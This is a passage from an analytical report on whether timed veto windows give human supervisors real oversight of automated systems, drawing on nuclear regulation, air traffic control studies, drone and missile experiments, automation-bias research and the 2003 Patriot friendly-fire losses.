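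The formula treats the time required as fixed, but people in the driving data speed up when the deadline is close. A supervisor with ten seconds will probably press the button in time more often than 12 per cent of the time, but she will do so by skipping checks. The formula is therefore best read as the chance that she would finish in time at an unhurried pace. When that chance is low, her failure to veto is poor evidence that she agreed.

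The other weakness is that a smooth curve describes variation in noticing and judging fairly well but does not account for the wait for attention when a supervisor has left the room. If she is absent on one occasion in ten and stays away longer than the window lasts, her chance of answering cannot exceed 90 per cent, even with a generous window. In the sixty-second example, her chance falls from 97 per cent to 87. A queue of earlier announcements can delay her in much the same way. Designers should estimate such waits separately, by watching supervisors at work, instead of using a larger value of *s* to account for them.

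### How nuclear regulators count time

Nuclear safety engineers have long had to decide when they can count on a person to act before a deadline. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Afterward, US rules required plants to separate such cables by distance or fire barriers. Some plants instead relied on operators to go out into the plant during a fire and set valves and circuit breakers by hand. In 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the industry that relying on such manual actions without approval broke the rules, and in 2007 it published guidance for staff who reviewed exemption requests.

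The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* distinguishes actions that are possible from actions that a plant may depend on. An action is feasible if operators can complete it within the time available. It is reliable if different crews can complete it repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high rate of success. Operators who succeed in one attempt out of three have shown that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable. In outline, the guidance asks for:

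**diagnosis time + implementation time + margin ≤ time available**

Diagnosis covers working out what is happening and deciding to act. Implementation covers everything after that, including fetching tools, walking to the right place, doing the job and checking that it worked. The time available runs from the first cue to when harm follows if nobody acts. If a fire could disable equipment at any point, the analyst has to assume it does so at the moment that leaves the operators the least time.

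The NRC wants plants to establish the first two times by demonstration. A plant picks an established crew at random, not just from crews with recent training. The crew has to diagnose the problem from realistic signals, and the tools stay where they would normally be. If an operator might start from the far side of the site, the timing should allow for that. Anyone who may have to perform the action should have no competing duty, such as fighting the same fire. The last two conditions address the wait for an operator's attention. A test of a veto button would miss this wait if the participants sat watching for the announcement.

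A real fire is harder to work in than even a good demonstration, and the margin covers the difference. Doors may be locked, valves may be stiff, smoke may slow people down, and some people cope worse than others with a breathing mask or with pressure. In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of six experts how large the margin should be, because a search had found no directly applicable data. The panel's work suggested a factor of two, so a crew that needed 15 minutes in the demonstration should have 30 in a real fire. The NRC abandoned the rule that this work was meant to support, and it presents the factor as an illustration of the reasoning, not as a requirement.

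The illustrative supervisor has a median time of twenty seconds, so a factor of two gives her a forty-second window. She would finish in time on about 88 per cent of occasions. To reach 99 per cent, she would need about 81 seconds, or four times the median. If her times varied less, with *s* at 0.3, the factor of two would be enough for 99 per cent. Trained crews who follow a written procedure may well have this smaller spread. A supervisor who faces a different proposal each time probably does not, so a margin taken from nuclear practice could be too small for her. Relying on a single demonstration adds another risk, because the crew may have been faster than most.

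Nuclear analysts break the time down in much the same way when they estimate the probability of human error. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* calculates the margin by taking the whole period before the undesired outcome and subtracting the delay until the first cue, the median response time and the time needed to carry out the action. Plants put considerable work into such analyses. One plant's evaluation under the 2007 guidance, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, runs to 98 pages and includes photographs of the equipment operators would have to handle and an attachment on how quickly smoke detectors respond.

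The NRC warns that when complex actions must be completed in a relatively short time, which it describes as tens of minutes at most, analysts may be unable to show by its criteria that the actions are reliable. Such actions involve walking through a plant and turning valves, so the warning does not imply that a veto needs tens of minutes. The requirement to demonstrate reliability applies to vetoes better than the time figures do. If a demonstration fails, the plant has to change the task or rely on something else, such as a fire barrier. By the same standard, a designer could count a veto as a safeguard only after randomly chosen supervisors, in the middle of their ordinary work, had reliably caught faulty proposals within the window.

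### When the difficulty lies in the decision

So far, the supervisor's judgement has counted as a step that takes a certain number of seconds. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods looked at a case in which experienced people could not settle on an intervention even without a deadline. Aviation authorities were planning to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their own distance from one another. Air traffic controllers would stop directing every flight and step in only when something went wrong. This is management by exception in a broader sense than a timed veto, because the aircraft would not announce each move and then wait for a countdown to end.

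Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly from an exception. They define an anomaly as a process that departs from what is normal or expected, such as two aircraft on converging paths, and an exception as a judgement about whether those in charge are handling the situation well and will go on doing so. If the crews have seen each other and one is already turning away, there is an anomaly but no exception. A computer can detect converging paths by measuring distances and speeds. Recognising an exception takes longer and leaves more room for doubt, because the controller has to predict what other people or machines will do.

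A computer may propose an unusual route for a good reason, such as avoiding a storm. A supervisor who vetoes every unusual proposal will stop many sound actions. To judge a proposal better, she has to find out why the computer made it, which takes up part of the veto window.

#### The radio failure

The future system did not exist, so Dekker and Woods staged incidents that might happen in it. In the one session they describe in detail, the participants were four working air traffic controllers with nearly 14 years' experience on average, an airline dispatcher with ten years' and a pilot with 32. They prepared with mock pages from future handbooks and then gathered around a single static picture of a radar screen. Dekker and Woods explained the traffic as one controller would to another at a change of shift, and introduced the problem. The participants discussed what to do and marked proposed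 movements on the display. There was no hard time limit, and the researchers filmed and transcribed the session.

In the incident, two streams of traffic crossed, and one aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. It had just reported starting a climb, but its altitude reporting had also failed, so nobody knew how high it was. Its flight plan led to its home base, where the airline could repair it. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport instead, and another thought it would fly to its planned approach point and wait there. The pilot doubted that most crews would carry on to their home base. Someone suggested asking the airline's dispatchers whether engine data showed a climb, but another participant objected that this would take a lot of coordination.

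The participants then considered how to intervene, starting with the strongest measure. One controller wanted to take direct control of all incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. Others replied that this would cause a scramble, and that the spacing might be twice what was necessary. The participants next considered leaving the aircraft free but having every crew report each manoeuvre before making it. A controller objected that a stream of such messages would be useless to someone already busy with an emergency. The objection matters for management by exception with a veto, which depends on the same kind of announcement.

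They then considered controlling only the aircraft at the front of the incoming stream. That would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which one participant thought could make matters worse. A general warning to the other crews seemed of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the other crews would see the aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays. That might not have worked, because the failure had also cast doubt on the silent aircraft's altitude reporting and collision-avoidance equipment.

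#### Too early or too late

Dekker and Woods identify three connected judgements in this discussion: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much authority to take from them. The participants did not agree on any of the three. Dekker and Woods report that other sessions in the series, which covered problems such as turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed that the judgements depend on one another.

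A controller who steps in early does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so she has to restrict many. She has little evidence to justify this, the restrictions slow traffic, and she may take on more aircraft than she can handle. If she waits, she learns which aircraft matter, but the situation may get worse. She then has time to instruct only a few crews, and has to take a great deal of control from them. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. They cite a 1976 report of a similar pattern in automated steel plants, where supervisors could not tell how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections and often let problems grow.

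Experience may not solve the problem. After a late intervention and a narrow escape, controllers tend to step in earlier next time. But after an early intervention they can't tell whether it was necessary, because nothing goes wrong either way. They may then gradually go back to waiting longer, until the next close call. A supervisor who cancels a machine's action lacks the same feedback, because she seldom finds out what the action would have done.

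Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm only shifts the dilemma of when to intervene to the choice of threshold. Somebody still has to decide how close two aircraft may come, or how crowded an area may get, before the computer calls the controller. If the threshold is low, the alarm goes off before there is a clear problem, regardless of what the controller knows about the traffic. If it is high, she takes over in the middle of an emergency and must go abruptly from leaving everything to the system to doing everything herself.

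They recommend that the machine report continuously on how hard it is working to keep things within limits, so that the supervisor can ask why and work out what is happening before she has to act. She would then do some of the noticing and understanding before the deadline starts to run. They don't test the idea. Continuous reports would also compete for the supervisor's attention, and the controllers made the same complaint about having every crew announce its manoeuvres.

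#### How far the study reaches

Six people discussing one incident cannot show how often controllers would fail to intervene in a working system. The researchers chose the incident to expose weaknesses and wanted the participants to explore as many possibilities as they could, and both choices made disagreement more likely. A single controller on duty would also have had to choose something, even if five colleagues would have chosen differently. With no time limit, the participants had longer to think than a real emergency would allow, and still did not agree. But they were looking at a static picture, which gave them no new evidence. On a live screen, the silent aircraft's position would have changed from minute to minute, which might have settled the argument about where it was heading.

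Dekker and Woods claim that neither training nor experience can remove the double bind. The study did not test this, since nobody in it had practised under the new rules. Better tools might also ease the bind. The controllers suggested closing a block of airspace to everyone instead of instructing each aircraft separately. The study is good evidence that the choice is hard for experienced people and that its parts depend on one another, but it gives no basis for estimating how many seconds a veto takes.

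A timed veto over a single action simplifies the supervisor's choice. The announcement identifies the action, and she can only cancel it or let it run, so she need not decide how widely or deeply to intervene. She can also keep gathering evidence until shortly before the deadline without making the action harder to cancel. But a faulty proposal may indicate a problem with the system that produced it. If one aircraft has mistaken a school bus for a military truck, the others may be about to make the same mistake. She then has to decide whether to stop them all, which may take far longer than a window meant for judging one action allows.

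## When a veto becomes nominal

Approval is nominal if it would have been about as likely whether the machine's action was right or wrong. A supervisor who signs a request without reading it gives nominal approval, and so does one whose countdown ends before she has looked at the screen. The term describes how much others can learn about the action from the supervisor's response, so even a conscientious supervisor gives nominal approval if the veto window is too short for her to check the action.

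### What silence reveals

Silence is evidence that an action is right only if the supervisor would probably have cancelled a wrong one. Suppose that 5 per cent of a machine's actions are wrong, that she never cancels a right one, and that she cancels 80 per cent of the wrong ones if she has time to finish judging them. If the window closes first, she stays silent. If her judging time follows the lognormal example with a median of twenty seconds, she has a 97 per cent chance of finishing within sixty seconds, 75 per cent within thirty, and 12 per cent within ten.

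Out of 1,000 announced actions, 50 are wrong. With a sixty-second window, she finishes judging about 48 of the 50 and cancels 39. The other 11 go ahead with the 950 right ones, so about 1.1 per cent of the actions she lets pass are wrong. With thirty seconds, she cancels 30 and lets 20 through, and the share rises to 2.1 per cent. With ten seconds, she cancels only 5, and the share rises to 4.5 per cent.

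If *e* is the share of actions that are wrong, *f* the chance that she finishes in time, and *c* the share of wrong actions she catches when she does finish, then:

**P(wrong given silence) = *e*(1 − *fc*) / (1 − *efc*)**

| Window | Wrong actions cancelled, out of 50 | Chance that an action is wrong, given silence | How many times likelier silence is for a right action than for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
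| Unlimited | 40 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
| 60 s | 39 | 1.2% | 4.4 |
| 30 s | 30 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 10 s | 5 | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| None | 0 | 5.0% | 1.0 |

Before the countdown starts, anyone who knows the machine's record would put the chance of error at 5 per cent. Ten seconds without a veto lowers that estimate only to 4.5 per cent, so the lack of a veto is very weak evidence that the machine is right.

The last column measures how nominal the approval is, because it does not depend on how good the machine is. If only one action in 1,000 were wrong, an action that passed a ten-second window would have a 0.09 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 0.1 per cent before the window. The low error rate would be due almost entirely to the machine rather than to careful supervision. A ratio close to 1 means that the supervisor contributed little. No single ratio marks the point at which approval stops being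 real, and a ratio of 2.5 may be good enough for a change of route but not for a missile.

More time helps only up to a point. In this example, sixty seconds is almost as good as an unlimited window, because she would miss most of the remaining errors anyway. If she could recognise only 20 per cent of wrong actions, the ratio would be no higher than 1.25 however long she had. Approval can therefore be nominal even without time pressure, as it was for some of Olson and Sarter's pilots, who agreed to changes they had not noticed.

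### The argument against short windows

The argument that a short window makes approval nominal runs as follows:

1. Judging an action takes time.
2. A short window closes before the supervisor has finished judging.
3. The system then treats her silence as approval.
4. Her approval is therefore nominal.

#### Does judging take time?

A study of the Tomahawk cruise missile shows what judging can involve. The US Navy was designing a version that operators could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in a single strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain mapped the choice of a missile for a newly discovered target as a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps in a decision and what the person knows after each one. The operator learns of the target, finds out which missiles could reach it, predicts how diverting each one would affect the original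 plan, weighs the options and chooses. Then she works out the commands and sends them.

If a computer proposes the missile, the operator saves time by skipping most of the ladder, but she also misses what she would have learned from those steps. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that an operator who only has to approve or veto the proposal may accept it whether or not it is correct. To judge it properly, she would have to do some of the skipped work before the veto window closes.

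A ten-second veto might still be real for work that the supervisor has done many times, with prompt feedback on the results, because experts recognise patterns quickly. The decision ladder allows for this, since an experienced person can jump from a familiar sign straight to the right action. If expertise cut the supervisor's median time from twenty seconds to five, she would finish within a ten-second window on 88 per cent of occasions instead of 12 per cent.

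But people need practice to become experts, and Cummings and Guerlain note that nobody had experience redirecting these missiles. A machine's errors are also likely to come in situations that only look familiar. In one of their examples, an intelligence agency expects a second target to appear soon. The missile that best fits the present target may then be the wrong choice, because the operator will need it for the second. The data on fuel, warheads and distance would look normal to an expert, so she would have to remember the warning and work out what it meant for this choice.

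#### Does the window close too soon?

A veto window is short only relative to the time the supervisor needs, so this premise holds in some cases but not others. A supervisor who has been following an aircraft for several minutes may have made most of her judgement before the announcement appears, while one who has just turned to it from another task has yet to begin. A veto can therefore be nominal to different degrees, as the table shows.

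Even a veto window too short for a full judgement can stop gross errors, because a supervisor needs very little time to see that a drone is about to fire on its own base. Suppose 10 of the 50 wrong actions are this obvious, and that she recognises them in a median of three seconds and always cancels those she recognises in time. With a ten-second window, she catches nearly all of these, plus about 4 of the other 40. She now stops about 14 wrong actions instead of 5, which may well justify having the veto.

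The remaining 36 still go ahead, and an action she lets pass has a 3.7 per cent chance of being wrong. Her silence is good evidence that the action was not a gross error but almost no evidence that it was free of subtle ones, so her approval is only nominal for subtle errors. Anyone reading in a log that the operator did not object needs to know which kinds of error she had time to see.

#### Does silence have to mean so little?

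The system acts whenever the supervisor stays silent, but how reliable her silence is as evidence that an action is correct depends on how she handles actions she has not finished judging. So far she has let them proceed. If she cancelled them all instead, her silence would mean that she had finished and found nothing wrong, and the chance of error after it would be 1.0 per cent even with a ten-second window, the same as with unlimited time.

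She would also cancel about 830 of the 950 right actions. An organisation that bought the machine for its speed would be unlikely to accept that, and a supervisor who wants to keep her job will probably let doubtful cases run. The argument against short windows is therefore sound where the errors are subtle, the situation is unfamiliar and cases go ahead when the supervisor has not finished checking them, but a short veto can still stop obvious errors.

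### The four-drone experiment

Writers on supervisory control often cite an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell as evidence that people with a veto rely too much on the machine. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the experiment more fully. The twelve participants were students, officer trainees and serving military personnel with an average age of 26, and nine had some flying experience. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour missions to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but participants had to get them to 19 targets on time, keep them out of danger, and answer commanders' questions in a chat window.

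Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation. One group read the schedule from a table of text, another saw it as a coloured timeline, and a third had a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested which deadlines to postpone. These three groups armed and fired the weapons themselves, while the computer did both for the fourth group. Up to thirty seconds before each of the computer's actions, a box appeared beside the timeline showing the target, the action and a countdown, and the participant could use it to cancel the action.

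Each participant dealt with 7 unexpected events on one mission and 13 on the other, where some came in groups of two or three within a minute. For example, a drone might have to return to base, or a new threat might appear on its route. Sometimes a chat message, accompanied by a sound, removed a target from the list, and destroying that target afterwards counted as a serious error.

Participants destroyed seven such targets on the busier missions and one on the quieter missions, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.034). Mitchell and colleagues found no significant difference in safety among the four levels of automation (p = 0.878).

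#### The claim of automation bias

Cummings and Mitchell conclude that the veto group showed evidence of automation bias. Its members seemed to understand the current situation best, yet they destroyed more wrong targets than either of the two groups that had a timeline and fired manually. Cummings and Mitchell infer that the veto group left the weapons to the computer without checking its actions against the updated list.

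But the group with the text table also destroyed more wrong targets than those two groups. Its members had to arm and fire every weapon by hand, so they could not have approved anything by letting a countdown run. Whatever made them fire on cancelled targets may also have affected the veto group.

Participants may have missed or forgotten the message, which came through the chat window and was not repeated in the veto box. Someone who remembered it could have cancelled in a second or two, but a longer window would not have helped someone who had missed it. People probably miss more messages when they are busy, which fits the one clear result. The delays in the experiment are also consistent with this. Mitchell and colleagues measured how long drones waited for a participant's attention, and found that 63 per cent of the waiting on quieter missions, and 72 per cent on busier ones, arose because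 participants had not realised that a drone needed them.

It is also unclear how well the veto group understood the situation, because two papers report the same p-values for different measures. Cummings and Mitchell say they measured understanding by participants' answers in the chat window. Mitchell and colleagues say they used an observer's ratings and dropped the chat measure because it did not agree with them. The veto group was about as slow to answer chat questions as the group with the text table. Mitchell and colleagues think the veto group was working hard to keep track of actions it was not carrying out. If so, the group was not complacent, but inattention could also explain the slow answers.

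The experiment was too small to settle the question. On the busier mission, each participant had about three chances to destroy a cancelled target, so each group had about nine. If a veto raised the true risk from 20% to 40%, an experiment this small would usually fail to detect the increase. The result is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, and it does not show that vetoes are safe.

The study also cannot show how long a veto window should be, because all three people with a veto had the same one. They did well on several other measures. On the busier mission they scored significantly higher overall than the group that received suggestions, and their drones spent the least time waiting. Cummings and Mitchell advise against management by exception where a wrong action would have very serious consequences, as with weapons, but think it may suit reconnaissance. Their advice is reasonable,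 but it rests more on the consequences of a wrong shot than on anything they measured.

### Hurry and reliance on machines

A short window might do further harm by making supervisors less critical of what the machine proposes. Several experiments bear on this, but most varied either the time available or the correctness of the machine's advice, not both.

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 16 people, mostly from MIT, had five minutes to match missiles to missions, by hand or with an automatic tool. In one of the two rounds, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to replan. The odds of greater use of the tool were about twice as high in that round (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither the quality of the plans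 nor the sequence of steps people followed changed significantly.

Using the tool more was often sensible. Its matches always met the fixed requirements, such as the right type of warhead, although they were usually not the best available. The person with the top score in the hurried round let the tool make a plan and then improved part of it. Some others said afterwards that they should have used the tool but were under too much pressure to think of it. Hurry may therefore also stop people from using a control that would help them, such as a veto button.

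#### When the advice is wrong

Cummings and Guerlain varied the quality of the advice in a test of 64 engineering students, who worked from a paper chart of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile twice, once with symbols ranking the computer's three best candidates and once without. For half of the students, the computer gave a wrong recommendation because it could not take a piece of intelligence into account.

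Students chose faster with the symbols, but their choices were not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.222). They did worse when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). The students with the wrong recommendation also had extra information to weigh, so they may have faced a harder problem. Cummings and Guerlain used a statistical test for paired answers, but different students received the right and wrong recommendations, so the exact p-value deserves little weight. The experiment did not vary the deadline or give students a veto. Because of the experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype would list the available missiles without recommending one.

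Other experiments found similar harm from wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) of military command decisions. All of the aids improved decisions when they were accurate. When they were wrong, people decided less accurately than they did with no aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific choice. A veto window also presents the supervisor with one specific choice. In a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of ice on aircraft, pilots followed wrong advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

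Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) that comes closer to testing a veto. Participants supervised a simulated industrial process. One aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants carried them out. Another also carried out the repairs unless participants vetoed them within a fixed time. Participants with the veto spent more time checking the diagnoses and coped better when the automation later failed completely. Perhaps they had attention to spare because the machine was doing the repairs.

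Manzey and colleagues warn that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice had a strong effect, so the cause is uncertain. In their own first experiment, with 56 engineering students, they found signs of complacency and automation bias to a similar extent with three aids that automated different amounts of the work. The most automated aid acted only after the participant confirmed, so that condition tested consent rather than a veto. These studies give good reason to expect harm from wrong advice, but they do not show that a veto makes people check less than other arrangements do.

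#### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) combined tight deadlines with wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university, drawn from nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

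In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference. Skill at the task may also contribute. During practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while members of the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the model, however, neither practice scores nor knowledge and experience of AI significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, which leaves both explanations in doubt. The two groups were also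 surveyed three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably includes many people who had nothing to reject because the AI agreed with their first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The cadets' figure is based on 516, so the paper can hardly have left out the trials in which the AI agreed.

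The experiment has three limitations as evidence about vetoes. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a supervisor with a veto sees the machine's proposal first and may find it harder to form an independent view. The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than anyone would accept from a working system. Finally, the experiment compared cadets with civilians, not 7 seconds with 10, so it does not show the effect of losing three seconds.

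The second experiment that Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues reported in 2004 is the only one of these experiments that varied the length of the veto window. Its published summary omits the share of wrong proposals that participants caught at each length, which an engineer would need to replace the assumed percentages in the table with measured ones.

### When errors are rare

A better machine makes fewer mistakes, but its supervisor may catch a smaller share of them. If one announcement in 1,000 is wrong and she sees 50 in a shift, a wrong one comes up about once in twenty shifts. She can therefore go weeks in which reading the announcements carefully has the same result as ignoring them.

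Even a supervisor who never loses concentration should cancel less readily when errors are rare. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, shows why. Suppose that each announcement gives her an impression of how suspicious it is, which she could put as a number. For right actions the numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for wrong actions they follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. She cancels whenever the number exceeds some threshold. If cancelling a right action is as bad as missing a wrong one, she does the least harm with:

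**threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)**

When half of all actions are wrong, the best threshold is 1, and she catches 84 per cent of the wrong ones. When 5 per cent are wrong, the threshold rises to about 2.5 and she catches 32 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it is about 3.6 and she catches only 5 per cent. She is equally good at telling right actions from wrong ones in all three cases. But when errors are rare, most of the announced actions that look a little suspicious are right, so she needs stronger evidence before cancelling makes sense.

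Missing a wrong action is usually worse than cancelling a right one, and she can lower her threshold to reflect this. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the best threshold at an error rate of 5 per cent goes back to 1. She again catches 84 per cent of the errors, but she also cancels about 150 of every 950 right actions. The supervisor in the earlier table, who caught 80 per cent of errors and never cancelled a right action, was therefore better at telling right actions from wrong ones than this one. For a less accurate supervisor, silence would be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

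#### Experience of failure

Experiments suggest that real people also check less when they have never seen a machine fail. Manzey and colleagues describe two studies from 2008 in which Bahner and others asked people to supervise an automatic life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one study and 75 per cent in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked it fully, and people were more likely to skip checks if they had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more such errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

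In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experience with it did. They also identified three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't check all the information that could contradict it, some see the contradiction but discount it, and some look at the right information without taking it in. A longer veto window would help people who skipped information for lack of time. It would probably help the other two groups much less, because they had already looked at the evidence.

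Repeated requests for consent can also make a veto nominal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask the user to approve some of them. Users who face one request after another may stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. It also warns of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects the training of later systems. If developers treat each approval as a sign that the action was good, nominal approvals will teach the system to repeat its mistakes.

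#### Measuring it

Rare errors also make nominal approval hard to detect, because only wrong actions can reveal it. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a log of 10,000 announced actions contains about ten useful cases, and people may not have recognised them as errors at the time.

An organisation could instead plant faulty announcements among the real ones and set the machine not to carry them out. If the supervisor let 18 out of 20 pass, her silence would be nearly worthless as evidence that a real announcement was free of that kind of error. Planted errors would also give her the experience of failure that many of Bahner's participants lacked. They would have to be rare, though, because a supervisor who meets one every hour will watch more closely than she would with the real machine alone. Collecting twenty would therefore take a long time.

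## Timed vetoes and brief approvals in weapon systems

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In one case the crew probably approved the shot, and in the other an officer seems to have accidentally triggered an automatic launch. Critics of autonomous weapons often cite these losses as failures of a timed veto because the Patriot has a mode in which it fires unless its crew stops it, but no official account describes an operator who watched a countdown and let it run out.

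### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery's computer classifies whatever its radar detects, and a crew in a control station watches the results. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it (management by exception). The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so the veto window extends past launch.

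Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify an object. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began to rely on it in the Gulf War of 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for a person to work through each engagement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

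That default suited the Iraq war of 2003 badly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very rare mistake makes up a large share of the alarms. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, records that American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets during the campaign. The two friendly aircraft lost to Patriot were therefore about one in 20,500 coalition flights, but 18 per cent of those units' engagements. An operator could know that the system almost never fired on friendly aircraft and still have good reason to doubt a particular alarm.

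### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery's equipment sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

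A minute is three times the median in the earlier illustration, so shortage of time explains only part of the mistake. The battery crew also lacked information that might have changed their minds. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado's encrypted identification system had most likely lost power without any warning to the aircrew. All coalition aircraft used a simpler signal as well, but the battery had not loaded its codes.

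The computer's criteria made the problem worse because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. An aircraft descending to land met those criteria.

The inquiry found that if the crew had let more of the minute pass before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

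It is uncertain whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. The British summary lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the word there means that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The summary also says that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, which fits the Tornado case. Hawley, however, writes that commanders let batteries "remain in automatic engagement mode" after the loss, which suggests that automatic was already the normal setting. If the crew did confirm the shot, they did so in a hurry and with bad information, and a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado.

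### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. In effect, they added a consent step to a system that worked by exception.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier over central Iraq. By Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found one of the F/A-18s instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

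Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The machine did something other than what the director had approved, as happened to the Airbus crew near Strasbourg who entered a descent angle and got a descent rate. An operator could still have vetoed the engagement by aborting the missile in flight, but an officer who believes he has only readied a weapon has little reason to look for a way to stop it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not terminating the engagement. Hawley thinks this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight.

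US Central Command gave a different account, which the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command post ordered the launch.

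Agreement between crews is much weaker evidence than it seems when the same fault can affect them all. If three crews each make a certain mistake once in 100 cases, independently, all three make it together once in a million. If the same interference or software causes the mistake in every crew, they may all be wrong together nearly once in 100. Adding a second reviewer to a veto therefore helps little if both reviewers see the same faulty track.

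The accounts differ on whether the officer meant to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a passage in which the command post ordered the battery "to launch status". That could be the order Hawley describes, which may partly reconcile the accounts. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that nobody would face discipline, but a board could still have recommended a reprimand.

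### Crew training and the limits of monitoring

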